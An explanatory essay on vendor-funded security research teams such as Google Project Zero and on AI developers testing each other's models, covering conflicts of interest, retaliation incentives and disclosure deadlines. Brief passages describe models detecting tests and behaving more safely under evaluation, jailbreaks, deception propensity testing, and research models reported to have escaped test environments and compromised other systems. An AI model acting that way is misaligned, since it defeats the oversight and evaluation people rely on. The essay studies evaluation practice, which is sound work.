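# Vendor-funded offensive research teams and cross-developer testing of AI models

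## What makes a tester independent

A vendor-funded offensive research team consists of staff whom a technology company pays to find exploitable security flaws, including flaws in products it does not make. Cross-developer testing is a newer practice in which one artificial intelligence (AI) developer runs safety or security tests on another's model. When two developers agree to test each other's models, the practice is called mutual evaluation.

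Google Project Zero is the best known of the offensive teams. According to its policy page (2019), its researchers report each flaw to the vendor and publish the details after a fixed period, normally 90 days, even if no fix exists. They report flaws in Google's own products, such as Chrome and Android, through the same channel that any outsider would use. The most visible mutual evaluation took place in 2025, when the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, which are direct competitors, assessed the safety of each other's systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts that exchange among the promising but early-stage developments in outside assessment of AI.

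A company that tests its own product has a commercial interest in finding it safe. A competitor does not share that interest, but it may have other conflicts that are just as serious, so it is unclear whether it can serve as an independent tester.

### Flaws in software and flaws in models

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its makers never intended. For example, a photo viewer might read an image's width from the file, reserve memory to match, and copy in the picture without checking that it fits. A file that understates the width will then spill data into neighbouring memory. The missing check is the vulnerability. An exploit is a working attack that uses it, such as an image whose spilled data takes control of the program. A patch is the corrected code that the vendor sends to users, which here might be one added line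 that compares the picture's size with the memory reserved.

A vulnerability usually takes further work to exploit. Google Project Zero, for example, typically discloses only one part of a chain of flaws, and an attacker needs substantial further work to turn the report into a reliable attack. Attackers also study patches to learn which flaws they fixed. A zero-day is a flaw that the vendor does not know about or has not yet fixed. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first and tells the public only after the vendor has had enough time to act. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) describes this practice as about thirty years old. If there is a disclosure deadline, the finder publishes on that date whether or not a fix is ready.

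AI products contain ordinary software with ordinary vulnerabilities, but cross-developer testing mostly examines the model's behaviour. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give output its developer trained it to refuse. An unwanted propensity is a tendency to attempt harmful behaviour, such as deceiving a user. A propensity evaluation measures how often a model attempts such behaviour in a staged situation, rather than what the model is able to do.

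Such flaws are statistical. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains that the same input can produce different outputs depending on the model version, its settings or chance. A single passed test therefore verifies very little. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for a flaw-reporting system, similarly says that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each independent run, the chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the rate is 1%, ten runs give less than a 10% chance of seeing it, and a tester needs about 300 runs to reach 95%. A tester can stop after ten runs and truthfully report finding nothing, or keep going until something turns up, omit the number of runs, and make almost any model look bad.

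A model's behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that training adjusts together, and nobody can point to the few that produce a given jailbreak, so there is also no line of code to correct. The developer can train the model further or filter its inputs and outputs, which generally lowers the rate of failure without bringing it to zero. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a workshop report, argued that a period of secrecy is useful mainly because it gives the vendor time to write a patch, so the case for secrecy weakens if no patch is possible. That seems right for a general weakness, but less so for a specific attack that a filter can block within days.

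A flaw that training has suppressed may return when the developer trains the model again. Developers change their systems often, sometimes only to make them cheaper to run, and Brundage and colleagues report that outside testers frequently get no early access to the changed version. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends tying every finding to the version tested. It also recommends that the evaluator test again after a correction and look for related regressions, meaning faults that the change introduced or revived.

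Testing an AI model raises two further problems that have no close parallel in the photo viewer. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research (2026) warns of "evaluation awareness", in which a model distinguishes a test from real use and behaves more safely in the test. It is also less clear what counts as a flaw. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* defines one as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design, which makes the developer's stated intentions the standard. *Building Trust* (2024) adds that the setting matters, since a model that produces unsafe images for some prompts is not a vulnerability in an application that never uses it to make images.

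The tester's identity matters more for AI models than for software. A vendor who doubts a report of a flaw in a photo viewer can open the malicious image and watch the program fail, so the finder's motives hardly matter. A report that a model deceives users in, say, 4% of runs depends on the tester's choices of prompt, setting, version and scoring rule. A reader who cannot repeat the test has to trust the tester.

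### Who can examine a product

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three conventional classes of audit. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, the auditor is a customer or other party that has a contract with the company, or someone that party hires. In a third-party audit, the auditor is ostensibly independent of both. A finer division is more useful here.

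| Tester | Usual access | Main weakness as a judge |
|---|---|---|
| The maker | Everything, including internal records | Its sales and release dates depend on the result |
| A competitor | The public product, or more by agreement | It sells a rival product |
| A paid evaluator | What the contract allows | It needs the maker's fees and goodwill |
| An unpaid researcher | What any user can reach | Little access, which the maker can withdraw |
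| A government | What law or agreement secures | Specialists are hard to hire and keep |

In self-assessment, a developer tests its own product and reports the result. The developer knows the product best but also has the most obvious conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on developers' safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early so that a release can meet its date. The conflict can also affect what gets published. Raji and colleagues report that Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing critiques of large language models, which later became central to the company's product plans.

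An outside evaluator is an organisation that tests AI models and does not build competing ones, whether or not the developer pays it. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator whose staff work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. Governments also test models. Brundage and colleagues credit the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation with finding safety problems before release, which developers then addressed, but doubt that most governments can keep pace with the industry.

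The conventional scheme for classifying testers fits competitors badly. Raji and colleagues call oversight external when the overseer has no employment or contractual tie to the company under examination. Project Zero easily meets this definition because it needs no contract with a vendor to examine the vendor's software. A mutual evaluation fails it on a strict reading, since the two companies have an agreement. The definition leaves out whether the tester sells a rival product, which most readers would want to know.

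### Four questions about independence

Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in fields such as finance, nursing homes and children's toys, and broke their design into five features: the choice of target and scope, the auditor's freedom from conflicted parties (including in selection and pay), the auditor's access and legal protection, the rules on method and qualifications, and what happens to the results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluators as independent when they can use their own judgement on method and interpretation, and communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. It adds that evaluators must be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time.

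A tester's independence depends mostly on who chooses the target, controls access, chooses the method and decides what is published. At present, the developer of an AI model usually makes these decisions. Kalkar and colleagues find that frontier AI companies largely determine what gets assessed, who runs the tests and what the public sees.

Choosing a target means choosing both the product and which aspect of it to test. An invited evaluator examines what the developer offers, when it suits the developer. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, describes outside assessment as something its member firms arrange "where appropriate". A tester independent of the developer can still choose badly. Raji and colleagues recount that the US standards institute NIST regularly tested facial recognition products for years without measuring differences between demographic groups.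 It therefore missed that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified, until an outside audit drew attention to the problem.

Software and AI differ most in the access testers can get. A tester can often install a program on a private machine and take it apart without asking anyone. Most leading commercial models run on their developers' computers, and outsiders reach them through an API, an interface for sending requests and receiving answers. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third Party AI Research* points out that the owner can restrict researchers' accounts and block some of their requests. Most outside evaluators have only this "black-box" access to inputs and outputs, while "white-box" access includes the model's internal workings. *Audit Cards* (2025) warns that findings can differ dramatically between the two. Holz's *Who checks what AI can do?* describes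 an extreme case in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems, and outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

Independent testers also need lasting access, because an evaluator who hopes to test the next model has a reason to go easy on this one. Brundage and colleagues consider this implicit pressure a weakness of current voluntary arrangements. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports that more data and computing power can make up for some missing access. This may help well-resourced testers more than small ones.

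A tester controls the method when it sets the rules of a test: what counts as harm, which measures to use, and which automated grader (a model or program that scores another model's answers) to apply. Adan and colleagues distinguish this from the lesser power to contribute material under rules set by others. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing and analysis, and no document shows that Kenya ran a model. A developer can also constrain the method without changing the rules, by allowing very little time for testing.

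Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators usually work under confidential contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. A reader of the published results may not know that a contract let the developer hold something back. Some withholding is reasonable, since a full account of a working jailbreak could help someone misuse the model. A tester's independence depends on who decides what to withhold and on what grounds. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders, would permit redactions only for a limited time and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

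### Funding as a separate conflict

A tester can control all four of these matters and still have a financial reason to prefer one result. Brundage and colleagues see a significant risk of rubber-stamping when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they audit, and they cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors depending on a few large clients. Insurers, regulators or an industry levy could pay instead, but there is little evidence yet on how well these arrangements work.

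Most of this concern is with money from the company under test. A competitor that tests a rival pays its own staff, so the usual remedy of finding another funder does not resolve its conflict of interest. Existing rules address this conflict unevenly. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside evaluations. One clause of the standard bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator financially or organisationally, but does not bar that developer's competitors from doing so. Another requires evaluators to disclose any competitor's equity stake, and a checklist item covers whether the evaluation staff also work for the developer or its direct competitors, as every member of the team does in cross-developer testing. The Forum's 2026 letter is stricter about embedded evaluators, saying that frontier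 AI companies should not own or govern them at all.

Medicine has a less absolute rule. According to Bak-Coleman, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat a panel member's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a drug or device that competes with one under discussion. The member may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could submit its test results on a rival's model but would have no say in the conclusion an auditor or regulator drew from them.

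## The incentives of a competitor who tests a rival's product

A company that publishes a flaw in its own product can lose customers to rivals who use what it reveals. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016), a game-theory paper, counts this loss along with the staff hours spent on the report, damage to the company's reputation and share price, and lost business with potential partners.

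A competitor that tests the same product avoids nearly all of these costs and may gain the customers who leave, so it has little reason to hide what it finds. But it gains more if a flaw looks serious, so it has a reason to exaggerate. If the two companies test each other regularly, each also has a reason to be lenient, because the other can retaliate.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how strongly incentives can affect what testers report. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year study of 473 of these plants. At plants that kept the usual system, technical agencies repeated the measurements and found that 29% of audits had falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. At the other half, chosen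 at random, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central pool, repeated a random 20% of their measurements and, in the second year, tied their pay to accuracy. Auditors at these plants were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported higher readings under the new one, so the reform did more than bring in more honest auditors.

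Duflo and colleagues introduced these changes together, so they could not tell which mattered most. That limits how far their results apply to cross-developer testing, which copies only part of the reform. The company under test no longer pays the tester, but nobody assigns testers at random, repeats their measurements or rewards them for accuracy.

### Going easy on a partner

Suppose publishing a flaw in a rival's product earns the tester 3 units of profit. The rival may retaliate, perhaps with a damaging report of its own, which would cost the tester 5 units. If retaliation comes with probability *p*, publishing is worth 3 − 5*p* on average, while silence is worth nothing. A tester that cares only about profit therefore stays silent whenever *p* exceeds 0.6.

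The numbers are arbitrary, but the threshold is always the gain from publishing divided by the loss from retaliation. A company probably faces a low chance of retaliation (*p*) when it examines software from a vendor that has no research team. In a mutual evaluation, the partner already has the staff and access it needs to retaliate.

Online marketplaces offer plenty of data on people who rate each other. On eBay before 2007, buyer and seller could each rate the other after a sale, and each rating appeared immediately. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined 700,000 transactions. When both sides left a bad rating or later withdrew one, the seller had rated second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who left a negative rating typically did so within a day of a negative rating from the buyer, but about three days after a positive one. Bolton and colleagues concluded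 that sellers were retaliating, and that this discouraged buyers from leaving negative ratings. They considered hiding each rating until both were in, or letting buyers give an extra rating that sellers could not answer. eBay chose the extra rating.

*Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) reports an experiment on Airbnb, the home-rental site, in which neither guest nor host could see the other's review until both had written one or the time to do so had run out. The share of reviews with negative text rose by 12% among guests and 17% among hosts, while guests gave 31% fewer one-star ratings, which the researchers attribute to less retaliation. However, the average rating from guests fell by only 0.25%, and one of the experimenters later wrote in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* that they had detected no effect on market outcomes.

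Two AI developers could similarly agree to publish their reports on each other at the same time, so that neither could soften or sharpen its report in response to the other's. Each could still respond in the next round of tests, however, because AI developers, unlike most guests and hosts, expect to deal with each other again.

Mutual forbearance is the tendency of firms that meet repeatedly to compete less hard, because each expects an attack to provoke a response. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, worked out conditions under which meeting in several markets makes forbearance easier to sustain. Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, illustrates their reasoning with two firms that sell identical products. Let *δ* be the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. A patient firm has a *δ* close to 1.

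- If both firms keep prices high, each gets half the monopoly profit in every period. A firm that undercuts the other takes the whole profit once, and the price war that follows leaves both with nothing. Half the profit forever is worth 1/(2(1 − *δ*)) times one period's monopoly profit, so the truce holds if *δ* is at least 0.5.
- In a second market, where future profit counts for less and the discount factor is *δ*², the truce needs *δ*² to be at least 0.5. That requires a *δ* of about 0.707.
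- If an attack in either market ends the truce in both, the firms can pool the two conditions into *δ* + *δ*² ≥ 1. This holds once *δ* reaches about 0.618.

Firms with a *δ* of 0.65 can therefore keep a truce in the second market that would collapse if they competed only there. AI developers that test each other's models also compete for customers and staff, so the threat of a fight over customers or staff could protect a truce over test results.

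The theory also gives reasons to doubt that such truces are common. Bernheim and Whinston found that linking two identical markets makes no difference when firms can see everything that matters. When they cannot, a firm whose sales collapse does not know whether its rival cut prices or customers stopped buying. In Thomas's single-market model, where demand disappears with probability *α* in each period, a truce requires (1 − *α*)*δ* to be at least 0.5. Even firms with a *δ* of 0.9 cannot sustain a truce if *α* exceeds about 0.44. A harsh test report is similarly ambiguous, because the partner may have come across a real problem or searched for an embarrassing one.

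Linking a truce to other dealings also makes a misunderstanding more damaging. Thomas gives an example in which each of two markets has a one-in-four chance of a bad shock that ends the truce there. Both truces fail one time in sixteen if they are separate, but seven times in sixteen if a shock in either market ends both. Two developers that let a harsh report disrupt their other business would run a similar risk every time one of them reported honestly.

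The evidence from other industries is mixed. *Competition in a Multimarket Environment* describes hospitals that were less likely to leave markets where they met many of the same rivals, and interprets this as a "live and let live" approach. But in *The Competitive Effect of Multimarket Contact*, Arie, Markovich and Varela (2012) showed that contact across markets can change a firm's output in one market by as much as 50% without collusion, and supported their model with data on US airlines. *Boundary conditions of the mutual forbearance hypothesis* proposes that forbearance grows as a technology matures, which would make it weaker in a young industry such as AI.

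A few mild reports between partners would not prove a truce, because the models tested may have few problems. Stronger evidence would be if a developer consistently reported fewer problems in its partners' models than in comparable models from other companies, and if the gap shrank when partners could not tell who had written which report. If there were no such gap over many rounds, that would count against the forbearance argument.

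### A fixed deadline as a commitment

A tester can protect itself from retaliation by committing in advance to publish. Suppose it has announced that it publishes every flaw after 90 days, whoever made the product, and that breaking this promise would reduce its payoff by *k* units through lost credibility. It then prefers to publish whenever 3 − 5*p* > −*k*, or *p* < (3 + *k*)/5. If *k* is 2, it publishes at any *p* below 1.

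The rule should also lower *p* itself. A vendor has less reason to punish a tester that publishes everything on schedule, because punishment cannot stop it from publishing next time. Publication also stops looking hostile, because the tester would have treated a friendly vendor the same way.

This only works if the tester rarely makes exceptions. By its own count, Google Project Zero has extended its deadlines in 10 of 2,103 cases. It has also reduced its researchers' discretion. According to ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*, researchers used to decide whether to publish a flaw as soon as the vendor fixed it or wait until the 90 days were up, but the team then made the full 90 days the default. Under a trial that began in July 2025, the team names the vendor, the product and the deadline within a week of reporting a flaw, so outsiders would notice if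 it said nothing when the date came. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier welcomed the extra pressure on vendors but worried that an announcement with no indication of severity could cause needless panic.

A deadline that suits the tester could still be bad for users. The economists Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu modelled a game in which a coordinator sets a deadline and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. The vendor tends to wait too long because it bears only part of the harm from delay. Suppose each day of delay causes users 4 units of expected harm from attacks, and the vendor loses 1 unit through complaints and lost sales. The vendor will keep delaying while each extra day saves it more than 1 unit in engineering costs, even when the saving is far smaller than the harm to users.

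A threat to publish puts pressure on the vendor to patch sooner, but publishing too early gives attackers the flaw before users have a patch. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theory paper on AI releases that builds on this model, summarises its result as showing that the optimal deadline lies between immediate publication and permanent secrecy. The paper also cites work by Eric Rescorla, who found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing vulnerabilities substantially improves software. If that is right, a deadline may make a competitor more trustworthy without making users much safer.

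A deadline also leaves the tester free to choose its targets. A company could give every vendor the same 90 days and still spend most of its effort on rivals' products. Disputes can also arise under a uniform rule, as they did in early 2015 when Project Zero published flaws in Microsoft and Apple products before patches were ready (Lemos (2015), in *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*). The case for deadlines as a commitment would weaken if extensions went mostly to the tester's business partners, or if vendors retaliated against scheduled publication as often as against unscheduled publication.

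### What others can check

A deadline makes it harder to suppress a finding but does not stop a tester from overstating one. Suppose exaggerating adds 2 units to the tester's gain, and exposure would subtract 10. The tester then benefits from exaggerating, on average, only if the chance of exposure is below 0.2.

For a working exploit, that chance is close to 1, because anyone who doubts the exploit can run it. Google Project Zero publishes demonstration code with its reports, partly so that other experts can validate the flaw. The tester can still overstate how much the flaw matters. Project Zero says it rarely disagrees with vendors about severity, but this is the tester's own account.

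A measured propensity is much easier to inflate. Suppose a model deceives users in 2% of runs, however the tester words the scenario. The tester writes 20 versions, runs each 100 times and publishes only the worst result. There is about a 65% chance that at least one version will show deception in 5 or more of 100 runs. The tester can then report that version's result truthfully, and readers will conclude that the model deceives users more than twice as often as it does. The tester can inflate the result further through the choice of automated grader, apart from any unintentional scoring errors.

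Other people can catch this if they have the prompt, the grader and access to the same version of the model. A fresh set of 100 runs would show deception about twice on average. The Gujarat experiment is encouraging because pollution also varies from day to day, yet repeated measurements showed that auditors' readings were too low on average. But repeating a propensity test takes more work than running an exploit, and outsiders may not have access to that version of the model. The developer under test has access, but it also has a strong interest in disputing the result.

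If independent laboratories repeated each other's propensity tests and usually got similar rates, the gap between exploits and propensities would matter less than argued here. But replication would still not reveal that a tester had found a flaw and kept it to itself. If someone else discovers the flaw later, the tester can claim to have missed it. Verifiable results therefore make it much harder for a tester to exaggerate a rival's flaws than to withhold them.

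### Why a company pays for the work

Research that makes everyone's software safer also benefits companies that pay nothing for it, but a company may still fund the research if its own share of the benefit is large enough. If Google would bear a tenth of the losses from flaws in a widely used program, it would profit from any research that costs less than a tenth of the losses prevented. Google's products depend heavily on software that other companies and volunteers write, and its customers reach those products through other companies' devices. Evans (2014), who announced Project Zero, wrote that people should be able to use the web without fear that criminals or governments are exploiting flaws to spy on them.

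Recruitment is another possible motive. According to Communications of the ACM, Evans hired the well-known hacker George Hotz for what *Wired* called a "hacker dream team". Researchers who want credit for their discoveries may prefer an employer that lets them publish. This explanation would be weaker if companies that keep their findings secret could hire the same people just as easily.

A company may also want a reputation for taking security seriously, or may want to hurt its rivals. Schneier points out that Google benefits when its findings reduce confidence in competitors' products. In an earlier post, *Good Article About Google's Project Zero* (2017), he praised the team's work but expected that it would be accused of targeting competitors as long as it remained inside Google. The two motives conflict, because obviously selective attacks would damage the reputation for fairness that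 makes the findings credible. One reader replied to Schneier's 2025 post that half of the flaws then listed under the new policy were in Google's own products.

Attacks on Microsoft and Apple products don't show which motive dominates, because both companies compete with Google and Google's users also depend on their software. Products that fit only one explanation are more informative. In 2014 a Google researcher discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, a free encryption library that many websites relied on and that did not compete with Google for customers. Many such findings would support the shared-dependence explanation. If the team repeatedly chose rival products that few of Google's users relied on, that would support a hostile motive.

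Shared dependence is probably a weaker motive for AI developers. A flaw in a phone's operating system can expose a Google customer's email, but a jailbreak of one company's chatbot usually doesn't harm users of another's. A developer might still worry that a rival's accident would damage public trust in the industry or bring stricter regulation. If that were its main reason for testing, it would probably focus on the failures most likely to cause serious harm, including those its own models share.

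## How Google Project Zero and similar teams handle flaws in other companies' products

Google announced Project Zero in July 2014. Some employees had already spent part of their working time on flaws in other organisations' software, and Evans wrote that their success had led the company to create a full-time team. Evans left the team free to work on any software that large numbers of people depend on, and it would pay attention to how real attackers operate and whom they target.

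Those criteria leave most of the choice to the researchers. Willis, who announced several of the team's rule changes, said that by mid-2025 they were concentrating on components that many products share, such as chips and their drivers. Their targets have since shifted. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero listed 44 reports of flaws that vendors still had time to fix, and 33 of the reports concerned Apple software, nearly all of it code that reads image files.

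Nine of the other eleven reports also concerned image or video code, from Samsung, Cisco, Ittiam Systems and Google itself. Attackers like such code because a phone may process a stranger's picture before its owner has opened anything. This looks more like a search through one kind of software than a campaign against a rival, although the list doesn't show why Apple received so much of the attention.

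### From private report to publication

For more than a decade before 2014, Google's researchers let vendors decide when a flaw became public. Google Project Zero recalls that many fixes took over six months and that some never came. The team therefore attached a deadline to every report. A typical report now goes through four steps:

1. A researcher sends the vendor a detailed technical description through its usual security contact, along with the date on which the team will publish. At this stage only team members can read the technical content in the team's issue tracker, its database of flaws.
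2. Within about a week, the team publishes the name of the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline.
3. The vendor works on a patch. The researchers often suggest one, and they help to check the vendor's version, because a first attempt is sometimes incomplete or introduces another flaw.
4. When the deadline arrives, the team opens the tracker entry to everyone.

The team doesn't normally share the details with other affected companies during the wait. It found that sharing reports in confidence increased the risk of leaks and slowed patches. If attackers are already using a flaw, Google's policy gives the vendor 7 days instead of 90.

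Entry PZ-579865125 shows how little outsiders learn at first. The team reported the flaw to Apple on 30 October 2026. Four days later, the public list gave the product as "macOS Frameworks" (shared code that Mac programs rely on) and the deadline as 28 January 2027, 90 days after the report. Nobody outside could tell how serious the flaw was or which framework contained it. Once Apple fixes the flaw, the team will move the entry to a second list, which gives the date of the fix, the number of days it took and, if known, the date the fix first reached a user's device. If Apple misses the deadline, the entry will go on a list of overdue flaws.

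Two weeks after this report, *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced new rules for the team but did not say whether they cover reports already pending. This could affect how long Apple's users have to install a fix before the team publishes the details. If Apple releases a fix on 21 January, day 83, users would have 30 days under the earlier rules, set out in Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, and the team would publish on 20 February. Under the new rules, the team would publish on 28 January, a week after the fix.

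### Flaws in Google's own products

Willis (2020) wrote that the same rules should apply to every vendor, including Google. Google engineers who receive a report about Chrome or Android therefore get the same deadline as other vendors.

A less obvious conflict arises when the team finds a flaw in software that another company makes and Google uses. Google could protect its own systems before anyone else if its engineers saw the report early. Project Zero says that normally only team members and a small number of Google engineers who work with the team part-time can read reports before publication, though outsiders cannot verify this. The team admits that the restriction can make things "a little awkward at the office".

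Project Zero's public list of overdue flaws had six entries on 3 November 2026. Five were in Google's Android software or Pixel phones, and the sixth was in a Samsung product. A team shielding its employer would be unlikely to publish such a list, but the list doesn't show whether the team searches Google's products as hard as it searches Apple's.

### How the deadline has changed

Since 2015 the team has repeatedly changed what happens after a vendor releases a fix. The table shows when the technical details become public, in days after the team reports the flaw. It excludes flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

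| Rules in force | Fix on day 20 | Fix on day 83 | Fix on day 100 | No fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 to 2019 | Day 20 to 90, at the researcher's discretion | Day 83 to 90, at the researcher's discretion | After the fix, with a grace period | Day 90 |
| 2020 | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 100, with a grace period | Day 90 |
| 2021 to November 2026 | Day 50 | Day 113 | Day 120, with a grace period | Day 90 |
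| From 13 November 2026 | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| From 2 February 2027 | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| From 3 January 2028 | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 |

Google (2015) first added a grace period, after criticism of how its disclosure deadline worked in awkward cases. In one case, Google had refused to delay publishing the details of a Microsoft flaw by the two days Microsoft reportedly needed to release its patch, according to Threatpost's *Google Adds Grace Period to Disclosure Policy*. The grace period let a vendor ask for up to 14 more days if it had a patch scheduled within that time.

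Willis gave several reasons for making the full 90 days the default in 2020. Hurried vendors had too often patched only the specific attack in the report, which attackers could then revive with a small change. Users also weren't safe until they had installed the patch, and a vendor that finished early could now use the rest of the 90 days to distribute it. Finally, some vendors had complained that they couldn't predict when a researcher would consider a flaw fixed.

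Willis (2021) reported that the incentive to finish early had not significantly changed how long vendors took to develop patches, and vendors still worried that the team was publishing before most users had updated. The team therefore gave vendors 90 days to develop a patch and users a separate 30 days to install it, a rule known as "90+30". Willis expected to shorten the two periods gradually, perhaps to 84 and 28 days in 2022, but the team kept 90+30 until November 2026.

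Silvanovich attributes the latest change to AI language models. They help attackers find flaws faster, so an attacker is more likely to discover a flaw before the vendor has fixed it. They also let attackers work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details for another 30 days no longer protects users much. The team has also been finding several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it can't negotiate with vendors over each one.

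Before setting the new deadlines, the team consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports. They warned that an immediate cut would expose users to attack while vendors were still speeding up their work, and that some vendors might stop trying to meet the deadline. In response, the team chose to reduce the deadline gradually from 90 to 30 days.

Vendors also feared having to fix flaws that Project Zero reported before more serious ones reported by others. A longer transition does less to solve this problem. Project Zero had already acknowledged that some vendors put its reports first, and hoped that more researchers would adopt deadlines so that vendors would rank flaws by impact. Silvanovich declines to adjust deadlines for severity, because attackers are just as likely to find a mild flaw as a serious one. The team reports only flaws that substantially affect security, which limits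 how much it distorts vendors' priorities, but a rival's researchers can still influence what a vendor's engineers work on.

The new rules also reduce the team's discretion. Previously it had to judge whether a vendor's change fixed the flaw and whether a grace period applied, and it often exchanged several messages with the vendor before they agreed. The team will still track fixes, but the publication date no longer depends on them, so it has fewer opportunities to favour a partner or disadvantage a rival.

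Silvanovich says the team will still occasionally make exceptions, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor design flaws that it waited 216 days to publish. The ten extensions it acknowledged up to July 2025 show no obvious favouritism and don't support the suspicion that Google reserves extra time for its partners, though ten cases are too few to rule out a bias. Four went to Apple, a direct competitor, and four to Samsung, which competes with Google in phones but also sells phones that run Google's Android. Microsoft received one, and the last was for Spectre and Meltdown.

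### The notice within a week of a report

Project Zero began publishing these notices on 29 July 2025 and was still updating its public list on 3 November 2026. Silvanovich's announcement ten days later mentions no change to the practice.

Willis aimed the early notice at what he calls the "upstream patch gap", the delay between a supplier fixing a flaw and users being able to install the fix. Suppose a chip maker fixes a flaw in a driver and sends the new version to phone makers. If a phone maker takes four months to include it in an update, its customers stay exposed for those four months. The notice tells phone makers that a fix may be on its way, so they can ask the chip maker about it and prepare an update.

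One objection to the notice is that it tells attackers where to look. Willis replied that the team would release no technical details before the deadline, and Google Project Zero argued that attackers gain little from knowing that someone has found a flaw in, say, Android's media software. This argument was more convincing in 2025 than it is now. If AI models let attackers search code as quickly as Silvanovich says, a list of dozens of recent reports about Apple's image code is a useful hint, even without details.

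Another problem is that the notice draws unwanted attention to vendors that supply their software directly to users. It does less good in these cases because no other company needs to prepare an update. Willis acknowledged this problem but said that such vendors accounted for a minority of the flaws the team was reporting. By 3 November 2026, Apple, which delivers most of its software straight to its own devices, accounted for a large minority of that year's list (44 of 107 entries).

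Willis expected little of the panic that Schneier feared, reasoning that people now accept that any complex software contains flaws. Security specialists may accept this, and they would also know that a long list of flaws can simply mean that researchers looked hard, but customers comparing two phones may not realize either point. The notice covers Google's products on the same terms, but the researchers still choose whose products to examine, which affects whose products appear most on the list.

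### Other companies' teams

Several technology companies besides Google pay people to find flaws in other companies' products. The table compares Project Zero with teams at three of them. The terms listed for those three teams are the ones they had long followed by 2025, and any of them may have shortened its deadline since.

| Team | Funding | Usual time before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero | Google pays its staff | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 |
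| Cisco Talos | Cisco, which sells network equipment and security products, pays its staff | 90 days |
| Zero Day Initiative | Trend Micro, a security company, pays its staff and buys flaws from outside researchers | 120 days |
| Microsoft's researchers | Microsoft pays its staff | No fixed deadline; they coordinate the date with the vendor |

Cisco and Trend Micro have a commercial motive that Google largely lacks. Both sell products that detect attacks, and they can use a new finding to protect their customers before the vendor releases a patch. A serious flaw in someone else's software therefore makes their products more valuable, even if they don't compete with that vendor. This gives them a reason to look widely for flaws, but also to exaggerate the danger.

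Microsoft's approach resembles the one Google's researchers abandoned in 2014. It avoids publishing a flaw that users can't yet patch, but it lacks the protection from vendor pressure that a fixed date provides. Researchers have since also applied 90-day deadlines to flaws in AI models.

### Searches by AI models

Google and Anthropic now use AI models to search other people's software for flaws. Project Zero develops Google's system, Big Sleep, with Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. In November 2024 Google reported that Big Sleep had found a memory flaw in SQLite, a database engine built into many other programs, and that SQLite's developers had fixed it before it reached an official release. Big Sleep has its own public tracker and joined the early-notice trial in July 2025, with the same 90-day deadline that Project Zero used.

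Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. About 50 initial partners used its Claude Mythos Preview model to scan their own code, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026). Anthropic also searches open-source projects for flaws and reports them to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd) describes how Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme in October 2026 and created three levels of access.

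A partner that scans its own code is assessing itself with another company's tool. Only the open-source searches resemble Project Zero's work. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, points out that these searches are also the only part outsiders can measure, because flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products don't appear in Anthropic's public ledger.

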